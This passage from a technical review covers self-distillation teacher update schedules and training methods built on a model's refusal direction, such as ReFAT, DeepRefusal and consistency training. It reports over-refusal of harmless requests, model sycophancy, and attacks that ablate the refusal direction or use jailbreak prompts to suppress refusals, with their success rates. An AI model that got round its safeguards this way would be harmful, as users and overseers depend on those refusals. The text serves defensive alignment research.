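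Hübotter and colleagues tested their coding models on instruction-following, writing and general knowledge. The original model averaged 43.5, compared with 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO, and 41.4 after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. SDPO caused the smallest drop, mostly on writing and open-ended requests.

The drops that Kim and Kaur and their colleagues found are much larger, and they affect an ability that the training was supposed to improve. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. There is fairly good evidence that self-distillation causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, but this doesn't show that a self-distilled model keeps everything the original could do. The tests also differ. Most of the benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues use for earlier abilities need only short answers, so losing the long, self-correcting reasoning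 that competition problems require would hardly affect the scores.

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a thinking model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions with itself as the teacher. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and answers shortened only from 4,612 tokens to 4,180. Supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy to 23.5% and length to 3,273 tokens. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, which fits the finding that the damage grows with how much the teacher's prompt reveals. But the gain was on the new task, so this result doesn't show whether the model kept its skill at mathematics.

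### Matching activations instead of outputs

Hidden states can also help correct the teacher. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute two directions from the model's own reasoning and apply them to the teacher's activations. One suppresses mentions of the reference solution, and the other encourages reconsideration. The student learns from the steered teacher's probabilities and needs no steering itself. On competition mathematics, this method outperformed plain OPSD and restored the original model's rate of reconsideration.

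Activation consistency training, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the activations themselves the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* gives the loss for a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it as

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\Big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big[h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big] \Big\|^2$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The target comes from $\theta_{\text{init}}$, the weights at the start of training, so the teacher is frozen. The stop-gradient is redundant in this formula, because training never changes those weights. It would matter in an implementation that computed the target from the current weights.

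The average over $t$ covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the wrapped prompt is "I like answer A" followed by "What is 2 + 2?", the loss compares activations on the question but not on the remark. Early attempts to match activations at every position made the models behave erratically.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations at a single layer gave 65%, so they trained on all layers.

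The output-based version fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompts as it initially answered the clean ones. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither harmed accuracy on a general knowledge test. The output-based version was better at stopping jailbreaks, but the activation version hardly changed how often models refused harmless requests. The activation version was probably weaker against jailbreaks partly because some of them add text at the end of a prompt, which leaves few shared tokens to train on.

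In both versions, the teacher's prompt contains less than the student's. The wrapped prompt includes everything the teacher uses, so the student can in principle match the target exactly by ignoring the rest. Because the teacher sees no solution that the student lacks, the student has no reason to learn unearned confidence. But the training is circular, as in the mushroom example, because the clean prompt adds no evidence about which answer is right.

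## How often should the teacher be updated?

Since a fast-moving teacher passes on improvements and errors alike, the best update schedule should depend on which of the two is larger.

### A sweep of schedules

Guo and colleagues ran the widest comparison, training Qwen3-8B on 1,890 four-option chemistry questions. At each step the student wrote four answers to each of 16 questions. The teacher scored each answer with extra text in its prompt, either a correct answer from the student's other attempts at the same question or, if there was none, feedback from the task. The table gives accuracy on 210 held-out questions and the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities, both after 100 steps.

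| Teacher | Accuracy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Run stopped at step 16 | – |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 22.5% | 5.23 |
| Refreshed every 3 steps | 67.3% | 3.66 |
| Refreshed every 8 steps | 59.6% | 2.64 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 66.9% | 0.84 |
| Refreshed every 20 steps | 62.9% | 0.70 |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0.42 |
| Frozen | 69.7% | 0.17 |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.5% | 2.25 |
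| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 71.3% | 1.86 |

When the teacher was updated every two steps, the student's final score was below the 25% expected from guessing, and its answers had grown until most were near the length limit. With updates every 3 to 20 steps, the scores go up and down without a pattern. Each setting was run only once, so small differences in this table mean little.

A hundred steps is also less than one pass through the training questions. When Guo and colleagues extended the runs to 300 steps, the schedule that had looked best at 100 steps performed worst.

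| Teacher | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 79.8% | 71.3% | 3.02 |
| Frozen from the start | 73.8% | 72.5% | 0.16 |
| Refreshed every 50 steps, then frozen at step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 0.42 |
| Refreshed only after progress | 80.9% | 80.6% | 0.78 |

The 50-step schedule reached its best score at step 187. Two steps later it scored zero, and it never recovered. Guo and colleagues blame the refresh at step 150, which copied the student while its entropy was unusually high. Later refreshes copied a student that was already producing repetitive text. The fourth row supports this account, because freezing the teacher at step 100 prevented the collapse. But freezing also removed all the later copies, so this result doesn't show that the copy at step 150 in particular was responsible.

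### Refreshing only after progress

The last row of the table is Guo and colleagues' own method, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh. Every five steps, the training program checks three conditions, and it copies the student into the teacher only if all of them hold:

- At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
- The average reward over the last five steps exceeds the reward recorded at the last copy by more than 0.05.
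- The longest answer in those five steps is at most 3.2 times the average length.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On chemistry, the student was copied into the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The student's average reward was 0.844 at the third copy and had to exceed 0.894 for a fourth. It never did, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

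Each copy requires a reward at least 0.05 higher than at the last copy, and the reward can't exceed 1, so the gate allows fewer than 20 copies however long training lasts. The method therefore updates the teacher while the student is clearly improving and eventually freezes it permanently.

Removing one condition at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Condition removed | Copies | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
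|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| 30-step minimum | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Reward | 6 | 78.1% | 0% |
| Answer length | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

Only the run without the reward condition collapsed. The program computes the reward by comparing each answer with an answer key, so the condition depends on labelled data from outside the model. A task without checkable answers would need a substitute. The reward also comes from the training questions, so a student that memorises their answers would count as making progress.

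### Does freezing matter more than age?

Guo and colleagues argue that keeping the teacher completely frozen between copies stabilises training, and that the teacher's age matters less. Their main evidence is a comparison between two teachers of nearly the same average age. A teacher refreshed every $M$ steps lags the student by $(M-1)/2$ steps on average, and an averaged teacher lags by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For $M = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the lags are 24.5 and 24 steps. The refreshed teacher gave a score of 75.5% at step 100, against 71.3% for the averaged teacher, and kept entropy much steadier.

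The two teachers match in age less closely than they appear to. Both start as copies of the student, but an averaged teacher takes time to reach its full lag, which averages only about 18 steps over the first 100 steps.

The rest of the sweep fits the argument poorly. Teachers that froze for 10 or 20 steps at a time scored below the averaged teacher with $\alpha = 0.04$, which never froze. The 50-step teacher did well, but it was nearly frozen too, since it changed only once, halfway through, before the end of the 100-step run. Over 300 steps, the teacher that stayed frozen throughout finished eight points behind the gated one. Long freezes seem to help, but the teacher also has to change at some point, and it matters a great deal which student it copies.

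With the 50-step schedule, accuracy collapsed to zero in all six runs on chemistry and biology (three random seeds each). It never did with the gated or averaged teachers. On physics and tool use, with one run each, no schedule collapsed. The table gives the best accuracy in each original run, followed by the final accuracy.

| Task | Refreshed every 50 steps | Averaged, $\alpha = 0.04$ | Gated |
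|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 56.0% → 0% | 56.9% → 47.1% | 57.3% → 48.5% |
| Physics | 70.2% → 67.0% | 72.8% → 66.0% | 73.5% → 70.3% |
| Tool use | 61.2% → 46.7% | 64.1% → 48.1% | 64.3% → 53.6% |

The gated teacher had the highest final score on every task with the same settings, which Guo and colleagues had already chosen using the short chemistry runs. When they varied those settings on biology, the final score stayed between 46.3% and 48.5%, and no run collapsed. But the gated runs still ended about nine points below their peak on biology and about eleven below it on tool use. The biology test also has only 50 questions.

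The best scores of the gated and averaged runs are also within about a point of each other on all four tasks. The gate's main benefit is that the student keeps what it has learned. Someone with a labelled validation set could get much of this benefit from an averaged teacher by stopping early. However, the best scores reported here are slightly inflated because they were selected using the test questions.

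### Two warning signs

Guo and colleagues propose watching the KL divergence between teacher and student after each copy. They interpret a brief spike as a sign that the teacher has gained a real improvement and the student is adapting to a new target. A harmful copy, they say, produces no spike, and entropy then rises slowly. They illustrate both patterns but don't measure how reliably the spike predicts what follows.

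The one-number model suggests that the spike after a copy may reflect how long the teacher was frozen more than whether the copy was a good one. With a copy every 50 steps and $\eta = 0.1$, the student closes more than 99% of its distance to the target before each copy. The copy then moves the target ahead by the full offset $b$, so the distance jumps whether $b$ is a useful correction or an error. With a copy every two steps, the student never gets close to the target, so there is no clear spike in either case.

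The average KL doesn't predict the score any better. Refreshing the teacher every 8 steps gave an average KL of 0.004 and a score of 59.6%, while refreshing it every 50 steps gave 0.005 and 75.5%.

The other sign is a growing tail of very long answers. In the run with a refresh every two steps, the ratio of the longest answer to the average began to rise about 12 steps before the average jumped. The average answer went from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88.

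False alarms are common early in training, when one to three of the 64 answers hit the limit of 8,192 tokens while the average stays low. In the gate, a false alarm only delays a copy. A missed alarm is more serious, and the ratio of longest to average length can miss a model whose answers have nearly all become far too long. Once the average reaches 6,690 tokens, the limit keeps the longest answer to about 1.2 times the average, so the model easily passes the length test. The average length therefore needs to be monitored too.

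### Why other experiments favour other schedules

Several other groups have compared teachers, usually as a side experiment.

| Experiment | Task and model | Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills and facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Expert demonstration | Averaged beat frozen; live diverged |
| Kim and colleagues | Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Full solution | Frozen beat averaged |
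| Zucchet and Linderman | Chemistry, Olmo 3 7B Instruct; school mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | One of the student's correct answers | Live lost entropy; averaged and frozen did not |
| Guo and colleagues | Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | One of the student's correct answers, or feedback | Averaged slightly ahead of frozen at step 100, slightly behind at step 300 |

The clearest conflict is between Shenfeld's group and Kim's, who used similar averaging rates. Shenfeld and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. Kim and colleagues used 0.05 and found that an averaged teacher shortened the student's answers and lowered its accuracy more than a frozen teacher did. They describe a feedback loop in which training makes the student more confident, which in turn makes the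 teacher more confident.

The direction of the offset could explain both results. In Shenfeld's experiments, the demonstrations taught the student things it needed, so updating the teacher kept adding useful skill. In Kim's, even a frozen teacher made the model worse at competition problems, because the solution in the teacher's prompt discouraged doubt. Freezing the teacher limits that damage to roughly one offset. With a moving average at $\alpha = 0.05$, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 100 steps, so they do little to limit how far the student drifts. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ made Kim's student degrade more slowly, but it ended up reasoning in the same way.

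The ranking of teachers could also depend on which checkpoint is reported. In Guo's 300-step chemistry runs, the averaged teacher is six points ahead of the frozen one on best accuracy but about one point behind on final accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on validation questions, which favours a teacher whose student peaks and then declines.

Results with live teachers are harder to explain. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the divergence to small random changes in token probabilities, which the loop amplifies. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, the same instability appeared as a loss of entropy in one run on chemistry and three on school mathematics. An averaged teacher with $\alpha = 0.05$ prevented it and behaved much like a frozen one. When they varied the learning rate on school mathematics, slow or frozen teachers remained stable at rates where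 a live teacher collapsed. A live teacher may therefore work at a low enough learning rate, which could partly explain why Yin and colleagues got their best results with one.

Entropy fell with the live teacher in Zucchet and Linderman's runs but rose with fast-moving teachers in Guo and colleagues' runs, even though both groups used the same chemistry questions, learning rate and mixture of forward and reverse KL. One difference is that Zucchet and Linderman's loss compares the student's 100 most probable tokens individually, while Guo and colleagues' compares only the top 20. Both losses group the remaining tokens into a single bucket and don't penalise the way probability spreads out inside it. Zucchet and Linderman found that keeping fewer tokens raised entropy, so the smaller number could have contributed to the rise in Guo and colleagues' runs.

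The runs also differ in the number of answers per question, with four in Guo's and eight in Zucchet and Linderman's. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the other answers in its group is right is 66% with four answers and 92% with eight. Guo's teacher would then have had a correct answer to learn from less often. The models and length limits differ too, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

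### A penalty on fast movement

Developers can also let the teacher update without restriction and restrain the student directly. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) use a live teacher with a worked solution in its prompt, and penalize the student for moving away from a recent checkpoint of itself. The checkpoint receives the same prompt as the student, without the solution, and they replace it every 64 steps.

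The penalty uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap:

$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_v \sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}$$

If the student gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each and the checkpoint gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is about 0.95 and the distance is 0.64. Identical distributions have distance zero, and distributions with no tokens in common have the maximum distance, $\pi$. The full loss is

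$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(p_{\text{student}},\, p_{\text{checkpoint}})^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ pulls the student toward the teacher and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because the checkpoint moves, the penalty limits the student's speed but not its total distance. In the one-number model with a live teacher and $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves 6.4 units in 64 steps. Adding a pull of strength 0.1 toward a checkpoint that is replaced every 64 steps reduces this to about 1 unit. The student continues at that rate indefinitely, whereas a fixed anchor would stop it.

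Jukić and Titov trained Qwen3-8B for 625 steps on competition mathematics and tested it on four other sets of mathematics problems, where the original model averaged 51.9%. They compared four teachers with and without the penalty.

| Teacher | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 55.7% | 57.9% |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 56.4% | 61.2% |
| Refreshed every 125 steps | 55.1% | 60.8% |
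| Live | 53.8% | 60.5% |

The frozen teacher scores higher than the live and refreshed teachers without the penalty, but lower than both with it. The penalty adds 6.7 points with the live teacher and only 2.2 with the frozen one, as one would expect if a frozen teacher already restrains the student. When the penalty controls drift, it hardly matters whether the teacher is live or refreshed. Their scores differ by 0.7 points, and ten repeats of the live setting had a standard deviation of 0.5.

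Keeping the teacher at the original weights was too restrictive. It lowered the score on the four test sets from 60.5% to 55.6%, and accuracy on new problems from the training source from 82.7% to 71.8%. The exact interval between updates isn't critical, since results were nearly the same whether the teacher was replaced every 32, 64 or 125 steps.

The penalty accounts for only part of the method's success. Jukić and Titov also use a matching loss that gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and an optimizer that scales each update by its estimated effect on the predictions. With the forward KL and an ordinary optimizer, the penalty raised the test score from 43.8% to 48.9%, still below the original model's score. If the teacher's targets make the student worse, slowing the student's changes reduces the damage but doesn't correct it.

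The live teacher did not diverge in these experiments, even with the forward KL and no penalty. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in Guo's runs. The extra text was also more stable because Jukić and Titov sampled the solutions from the original model before training and kept only those with correct answers.

### Following the student within an answer

A teacher with frozen weights can still produce changing targets, because its input depends on the student. In Guo's experiments, the teacher's prompt usually contains one of the student's recent answers. If those answers become shorter or more repetitive, the teacher will produce different targets.

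The teacher also scores each token after reading everything the student has written so far. If the student writes 7 × 8 = 54 early in a solution, even a teacher with the right solution in its prompt may well assign the highest probability to a next line that uses 54. As the answer gets longer and the student builds on the mistake, more of the teacher's input is consistent with it, so the teacher's predictions may move further from the correct solution.

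A teacher given a full solution is unlikely to correct this, because it tends to discourage second thoughts. Kim and colleagues measured the KL divergence between teacher and student at words that mark hesitation. The divergence was above average at all of these words, and 6.8 times the average at one form of "Hmm".

No update schedule addresses this problem, but scoring only the early part of each answer might, because mistakes would have less text in which to build up. That would fit the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which improved when trained on short answers but got worse when trained on long ones.

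## Should a direction used in training be recomputed as the model changes?

As with teachers, developers can keep the direction they measured at the start of training or measure it again as the weights change. Training can change what a direction's coordinates represent, so the same direction may have a different meaning in a later version of the model. A teacher's output doesn't have this problem because it is a distribution over tokens, and "yes" is the same token in every version.

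### How far the refusal direction moves

Du and colleagues found that the drift in three fine-tuned chat models was sharpest in the first of ten passes through the data and varied by layer. It grew with depth in the two Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. In all three models, it was also large in the layers nearest the output.

The models became much easier to attack at the same time. To test whether the two changes were linked, Du and colleagues added the penalty described earlier to the fine-tuning loss:

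$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\Big|\,\hat r^{(l)}\cdot\big(h^{(l)}_{j} - h^{(l)}_{j,0}\big)\Big|$$

Here $\hat r^{(l)}$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, scaled to length 1. The other two vectors are the current activation on token $j$ of the training answer and the activation on that token before fine-tuning. If the direction is (1, 0), the penalty is 0 when an activation moves from (3, 1) to (3, 4) and 2 when it moves from (3, 1) to (5, 1).

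The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful requests. An attack counts as a success if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
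| Strong penalty first, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

In all of these penalised runs, accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. When Du and colleagues kept the strong penalty on throughout, attacks succeeded less often than with the light penalty, but the models gained less in reasoning than they otherwise would have. Using the strong penalty only at the start avoids that loss but requires longer training, with about four extra passes through the data for the two Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2.

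Du and colleagues say the early penalty is a way to get the model through the period of sharpest drift. This explanation fits the Llama models better than Qwen2, whose extra phase lasted longer than the ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning that followed. The safety examples also helped, cutting attack success on Llama 2 to 35.3% without any penalty.

The penalty reduced both the drift and the attacks, which supports a link between them. But it preserves both the strength and the orientation of the refusal signal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The penalty also doesn't rule out drift. If the direction is (2, 0) and every activation keeps its first coordinate, training can still separate harmful from harmless requests along the second coordinate and make the new direction (2, 2). The penalty is still zero, although the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71.

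Other kinds of training move the direction much less. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured it at five published stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction at every layer, from the first round of instruction training through preference training and reinforcement learning. The stages differ in both data and method, so we can't tell from this comparison what kept the direction stable.

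Even so, removing the same direction after the first round of instruction training suppressed far fewer refusals than removing it from the later versions of the model. A cosine near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction still has the same effect.

### Recomputing the direction every four steps

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method Yu and colleagues use, recomputes a separate direction for each layer every four training steps. It removes each direction at its own layer on some harmful requests. On the other harmful requests, the model learns to refuse with its activations unchanged, and on harmless ones it learns to give helpful answers. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

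This vector was chosen for removal because successful jailbreaks have much the same effect as removing it. Yu and colleagues compared activations on harmful requests before and after four kinds of attack on the prompt. All four moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

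The most direct test of ReFAT is an attack that suppresses the refusal direction inside the finished model. The table gives its success rate.

| Model | Before training | Refusal training without removal | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Attacks through the prompt also became less effective. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates of the two strongest fell from 27.1% to 13.3% and from 29.9% to 11.5%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed (65.9 to 65.2). Recomputing the directions requires only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra gradient calculations.

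The model probably didn't achieve these results just by learning to refuse whenever the component along the direction is missing. It could have learned this shortcut because training removes the direction only on harmful requests, so a missing component could indicate that a request is harmful. But the attack in the test sets the component to its average on harmless requests instead of zero, so a model that relied on the shortcut would probably have failed.

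ReFAT was weaker against prompts that led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the directions from more varied requests. Their comparison of defences shows that ReFAT works, but it doesn't include a version with fixed directions, so it doesn't show whether recomputing them is the reason.

### Keeping one fixed direction

Xie and colleagues tried both approaches and settled on a fixed direction. In their method, DeepRefusal, they first choose a single vector for the whole model using the two tests described earlier, adding the vector and removing it. During training, they remove this vector at randomly chosen layers and tokens. They also train the model to refuse even when a harmful answer has already begun.

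Directions recomputed during training were reportedly very unstable and seldom passed both tests. The table compares versions of the method on Llama-3-8B under two attacks. One removes a direction measured on the trained model, and the other removes the original model's direction.

| Direction removed in training | Attack with a newly measured direction | Attack with the original direction |
|---|---|---|
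| None | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| One fixed direction | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| A fixed direction for each layer | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Recomputed, as in ReFAT | 75.8% | 69.3% |

ReFAT's defence may have failed because it uses unselected directions at every layer, rather than because it recomputes them. The version with a separate fixed direction for each layer did just as badly. The missing experiment would recompute a single direction during training and select it again with the two tests.

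In the first row, both failed versions did about as well against a newly measured direction as training with no removal. Because both had almost no effect, comparing them gives little evidence about which is better.

Removal also seems to work only above a threshold. DeepRefusal picks each layer with probability $p$, then each token within it with the same probability, so it removes the direction at a fraction $p^2$ of positions. With the single fixed direction, the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time when $p$ was 0.3, but only 3.3% of the time when it was 0.5. (The same setting gives 0.2% in the main comparison, so results vary a little between runs or tests.)

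A slightly wrong direction could push a method below that threshold. If the removed vector has cosine $c$ with the vector that controls refusal, removing it leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of the refusal signal. At a cosine of 0.71, half the signal remains. The model can still refuse using that half, so training puts little pressure on it to build a second mechanism. The gap between 75.8% and 0.2% could therefore come from a modest difference in the quality of the directions.

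Raising $p$ also increased the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 23.5% at $p = 0.3$ to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

The recomputed version may also have differed from the fixed versions by leaving out training examples that contain the start of a harmful answer, since ReFAT doesn't use them. It failed 76.2% of the time against attacks that supply such an opening, while both fixed versions failed 0.4% of the time. Training without those examples gave a similar failure rate, 83.7%.

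These results are also consistent with the 10.4% attack success rate that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT on the same model, because the two attacks differ. Yu's attack suppresses a separate direction at each layer, which is what ReFAT trains against, while Xie's removes the single selected direction that DeepRefusal trains against. Before either method was applied, Yu's attack succeeded 53.3% of the time and Xie's 92.5%. Each method did well against the attack that most resembled its own training. That resemblance can't fully explain DeepRefusal's results, because it also held attacks that constructed the direction in three other ways to success rates of 1.3% or less.

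### Stale directions and renamed ones

The refusal direction from the earlier example, (2, 0), illustrates how a fixed direction becomes outdated. Activations initially average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Training keeps removing the first coordinate and rewarding refusals. The model learns to raise the second coordinate on harmful requests, and their average becomes (3, 3).

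Removing the old direction now leaves (0, 3) and (0, 1). The model can still distinguish the two groups, so the training loss is low and the defence appears to work. But the new direction is (2, 2), and removing it takes both averages to (0, 0). The model has learned to resist removal of the old direction, which no longer captures the whole refusal signal.

Training with a fixed direction seems to have left Llama-2-7B vulnerable when Xie and colleagues applied DeepRefusal to it. Attacks that removed the original direction never succeeded after training, but attacks that removed a newly measured one succeeded 36.9% of the time. On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, both attacks succeeded less than 1.5% of the time, so a fixed direction doesn't always leave a model vulnerable in this way.

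Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a direction outdated. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to remove or weaken the refusal direction, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data in which only about one answer in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%, but on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed along the old direction returned. The models had recovered the behaviour through a different mechanism, so a training method or monitor that tracked only the old direction would have detected almost no change.

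In a separate experiment, Glass and colleagues used reinforcement learning with different data, and the refusal rate stayed at 7%. They attribute the recovery to how strongly the training data pushes toward refusal, so how long ago the direction was computed may, by itself, matter little.

Recomputing the direction keeps it up to date as the model changes, but may make it a worse measure of refusal. A difference of means picks up everything that separates the two sets of requests, including their topics and style. If training spreads refusal over many features, these other differences may come to dominate the new vector.

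The base version of OLMo 2, before instruction training, is the extreme case because it hardly refuses anything. The subtraction still returns a vector, but when Labunets removed it, refusals barely changed because there was almost no refusal for it to represent.

Training against attacks on activations can also improve a new measurement of the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama-2-7B trained to behave well while an adversary disturbed its activations. Unlike the removal step in ReFAT, this adversary could push in any direction. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original chat model. The researchers had expected the training to scatter the refusal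 signal.

The refusal direction measured on the trained model was the most effective one to remove, both from that model and from the two other models tested. In this case, keeping the original direction would have meant using a less accurate one.

A sensible compromise would be to recompute the direction periodically but adopt the new vector only if it passes the addition and removal tests. This resembles the gated teacher of Guo and colleagues, which copies the student only after progress. The instability that Xie and colleagues describe suggests that many new vectors would fail, so the program would keep the old one for long periods. It should at least report those failures, because they may mean that neither vector represents refusal well any more.

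### Vectors computed before training

A fixed vector seems to last longer in methods that use a direction to add a behaviour during training. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces vector-steered policy optimization, which teaches a model a style, such as expert-level explanation, while also rewarding correct answers. The method computes its vector once, before reinforcement learning starts.

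To build the vector, the researchers have the model answer a set of questions, and a stronger model rewrites each answer in two opposite styles, which serve as the labels. They run 200 of these pairs through the model they intend to train and take the difference between the two styles' mean activations. They keep the vector from the layer where it works best.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question with different amounts of the vector added, for example with strengths $\beta$ of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for an answer is

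$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\beta$$

where $w$ sets how much the style counts. The training program compares the rewards within the group, as in GRPO, and updates the model without the vector. Over time, the model learns to write as if someone were still adding it.

The style part of this reward depends only on how much of the vector the program added, and no step checks whether the answer is more expert. If all five answers are correct, subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, whatever the value of $w$. The scores would be the same if the vector had stopped affecting expertise and now made answers longer, and training would then reward length.

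In the experiments, the vectors seem to have kept representing roughly the right styles as the model changed. On a broad knowledge test, training Qwen3-4B toward expert explanations raised its expertise score, as judged by another model, from 26.3 to 64.3 and its accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Training with a vector for simple explanations lowered the expertise score to 12.4. The expertise scores are good evidence because the judge was not part of the training loop.

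Zhang and colleagues also added the original expert vector to versions of the model saved during training, and later versions gave steadily more expert answers. They conclude that the vector stays effective without recomputation. But training was making the model more expert even without the vector, so the rising scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Comparing each version with and without the vector would isolate its effect.

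Preventative steering adds a vector during training for the opposite purpose, to keep the model from learning a trait. It uses persona vectors, which researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy. If fine-tuning data would make a model more sycophantic, developers add the sycophancy vector to its activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Developers remove the vector after training.

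In a simplified case, a value of 3 along the sycophancy direction fits the training data best, and the added vector supplies all 3. The weights then have nothing to learn along that direction, and the value returns to zero when the vector is removed. But if the vector was computed from the original model, and training rotates the sycophancy direction until it is at a right angle to that vector, the vector no longer supplies any of the 3. The weights learn the full value, and the trait remains after training.

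In ReFAT and DeepRefusal, the model lowers its loss by learning to refuse without the removed direction, so successful training makes the direction outdated. The vector could also become outdated in VSPO and preventative steering, but their losses don't encourage the model to stop using it. The case for recomputing is therefore strongest when training removes a direction, although that is also when a new measurement is most likely to pick up something else.

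### More than one refusal direction

The argument so far has assumed that a model has one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

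Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength rose, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

The directions' effects differed more when they were removed. Without the safety direction, the model almost stopped refusing unsafe requests but still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

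A recomputed direction can move because the mix of requests changed, even if the model did not. Suppose one kind of harmful request has the direction (2, 0) and another has (0, 2), measured against the same harmless requests. A sample with 24 requests of the first kind and 8 of the second gives (1.5, 0.5), and swapping the proportions gives (0.5, 1.5). The cosine between the two results is 0.6, even though the model is the same. ReFAT draws a new random sample each time it recomputes the direction, so some of the direction's movement may come from the mix of requests, on top of ordinary sampling noise. Keeping the proportion of each category fixed would remove this source of change.

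The number of directions refusal occupies depends partly on the training data. Labunets attributes the single direction to training data in which nearly all refusals begin with the same words. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", training on the first word pushes the activations for every harmful request in a similar direction. Training on more varied openings spreads the push over more directions.

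The measure for this is the stable rank of a matrix $M$, which is roughly the number of directions that share its variation:

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a table is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest direction. For a table that records the first word of each refusal, this equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same word and 4 if they are split evenly among four first words.

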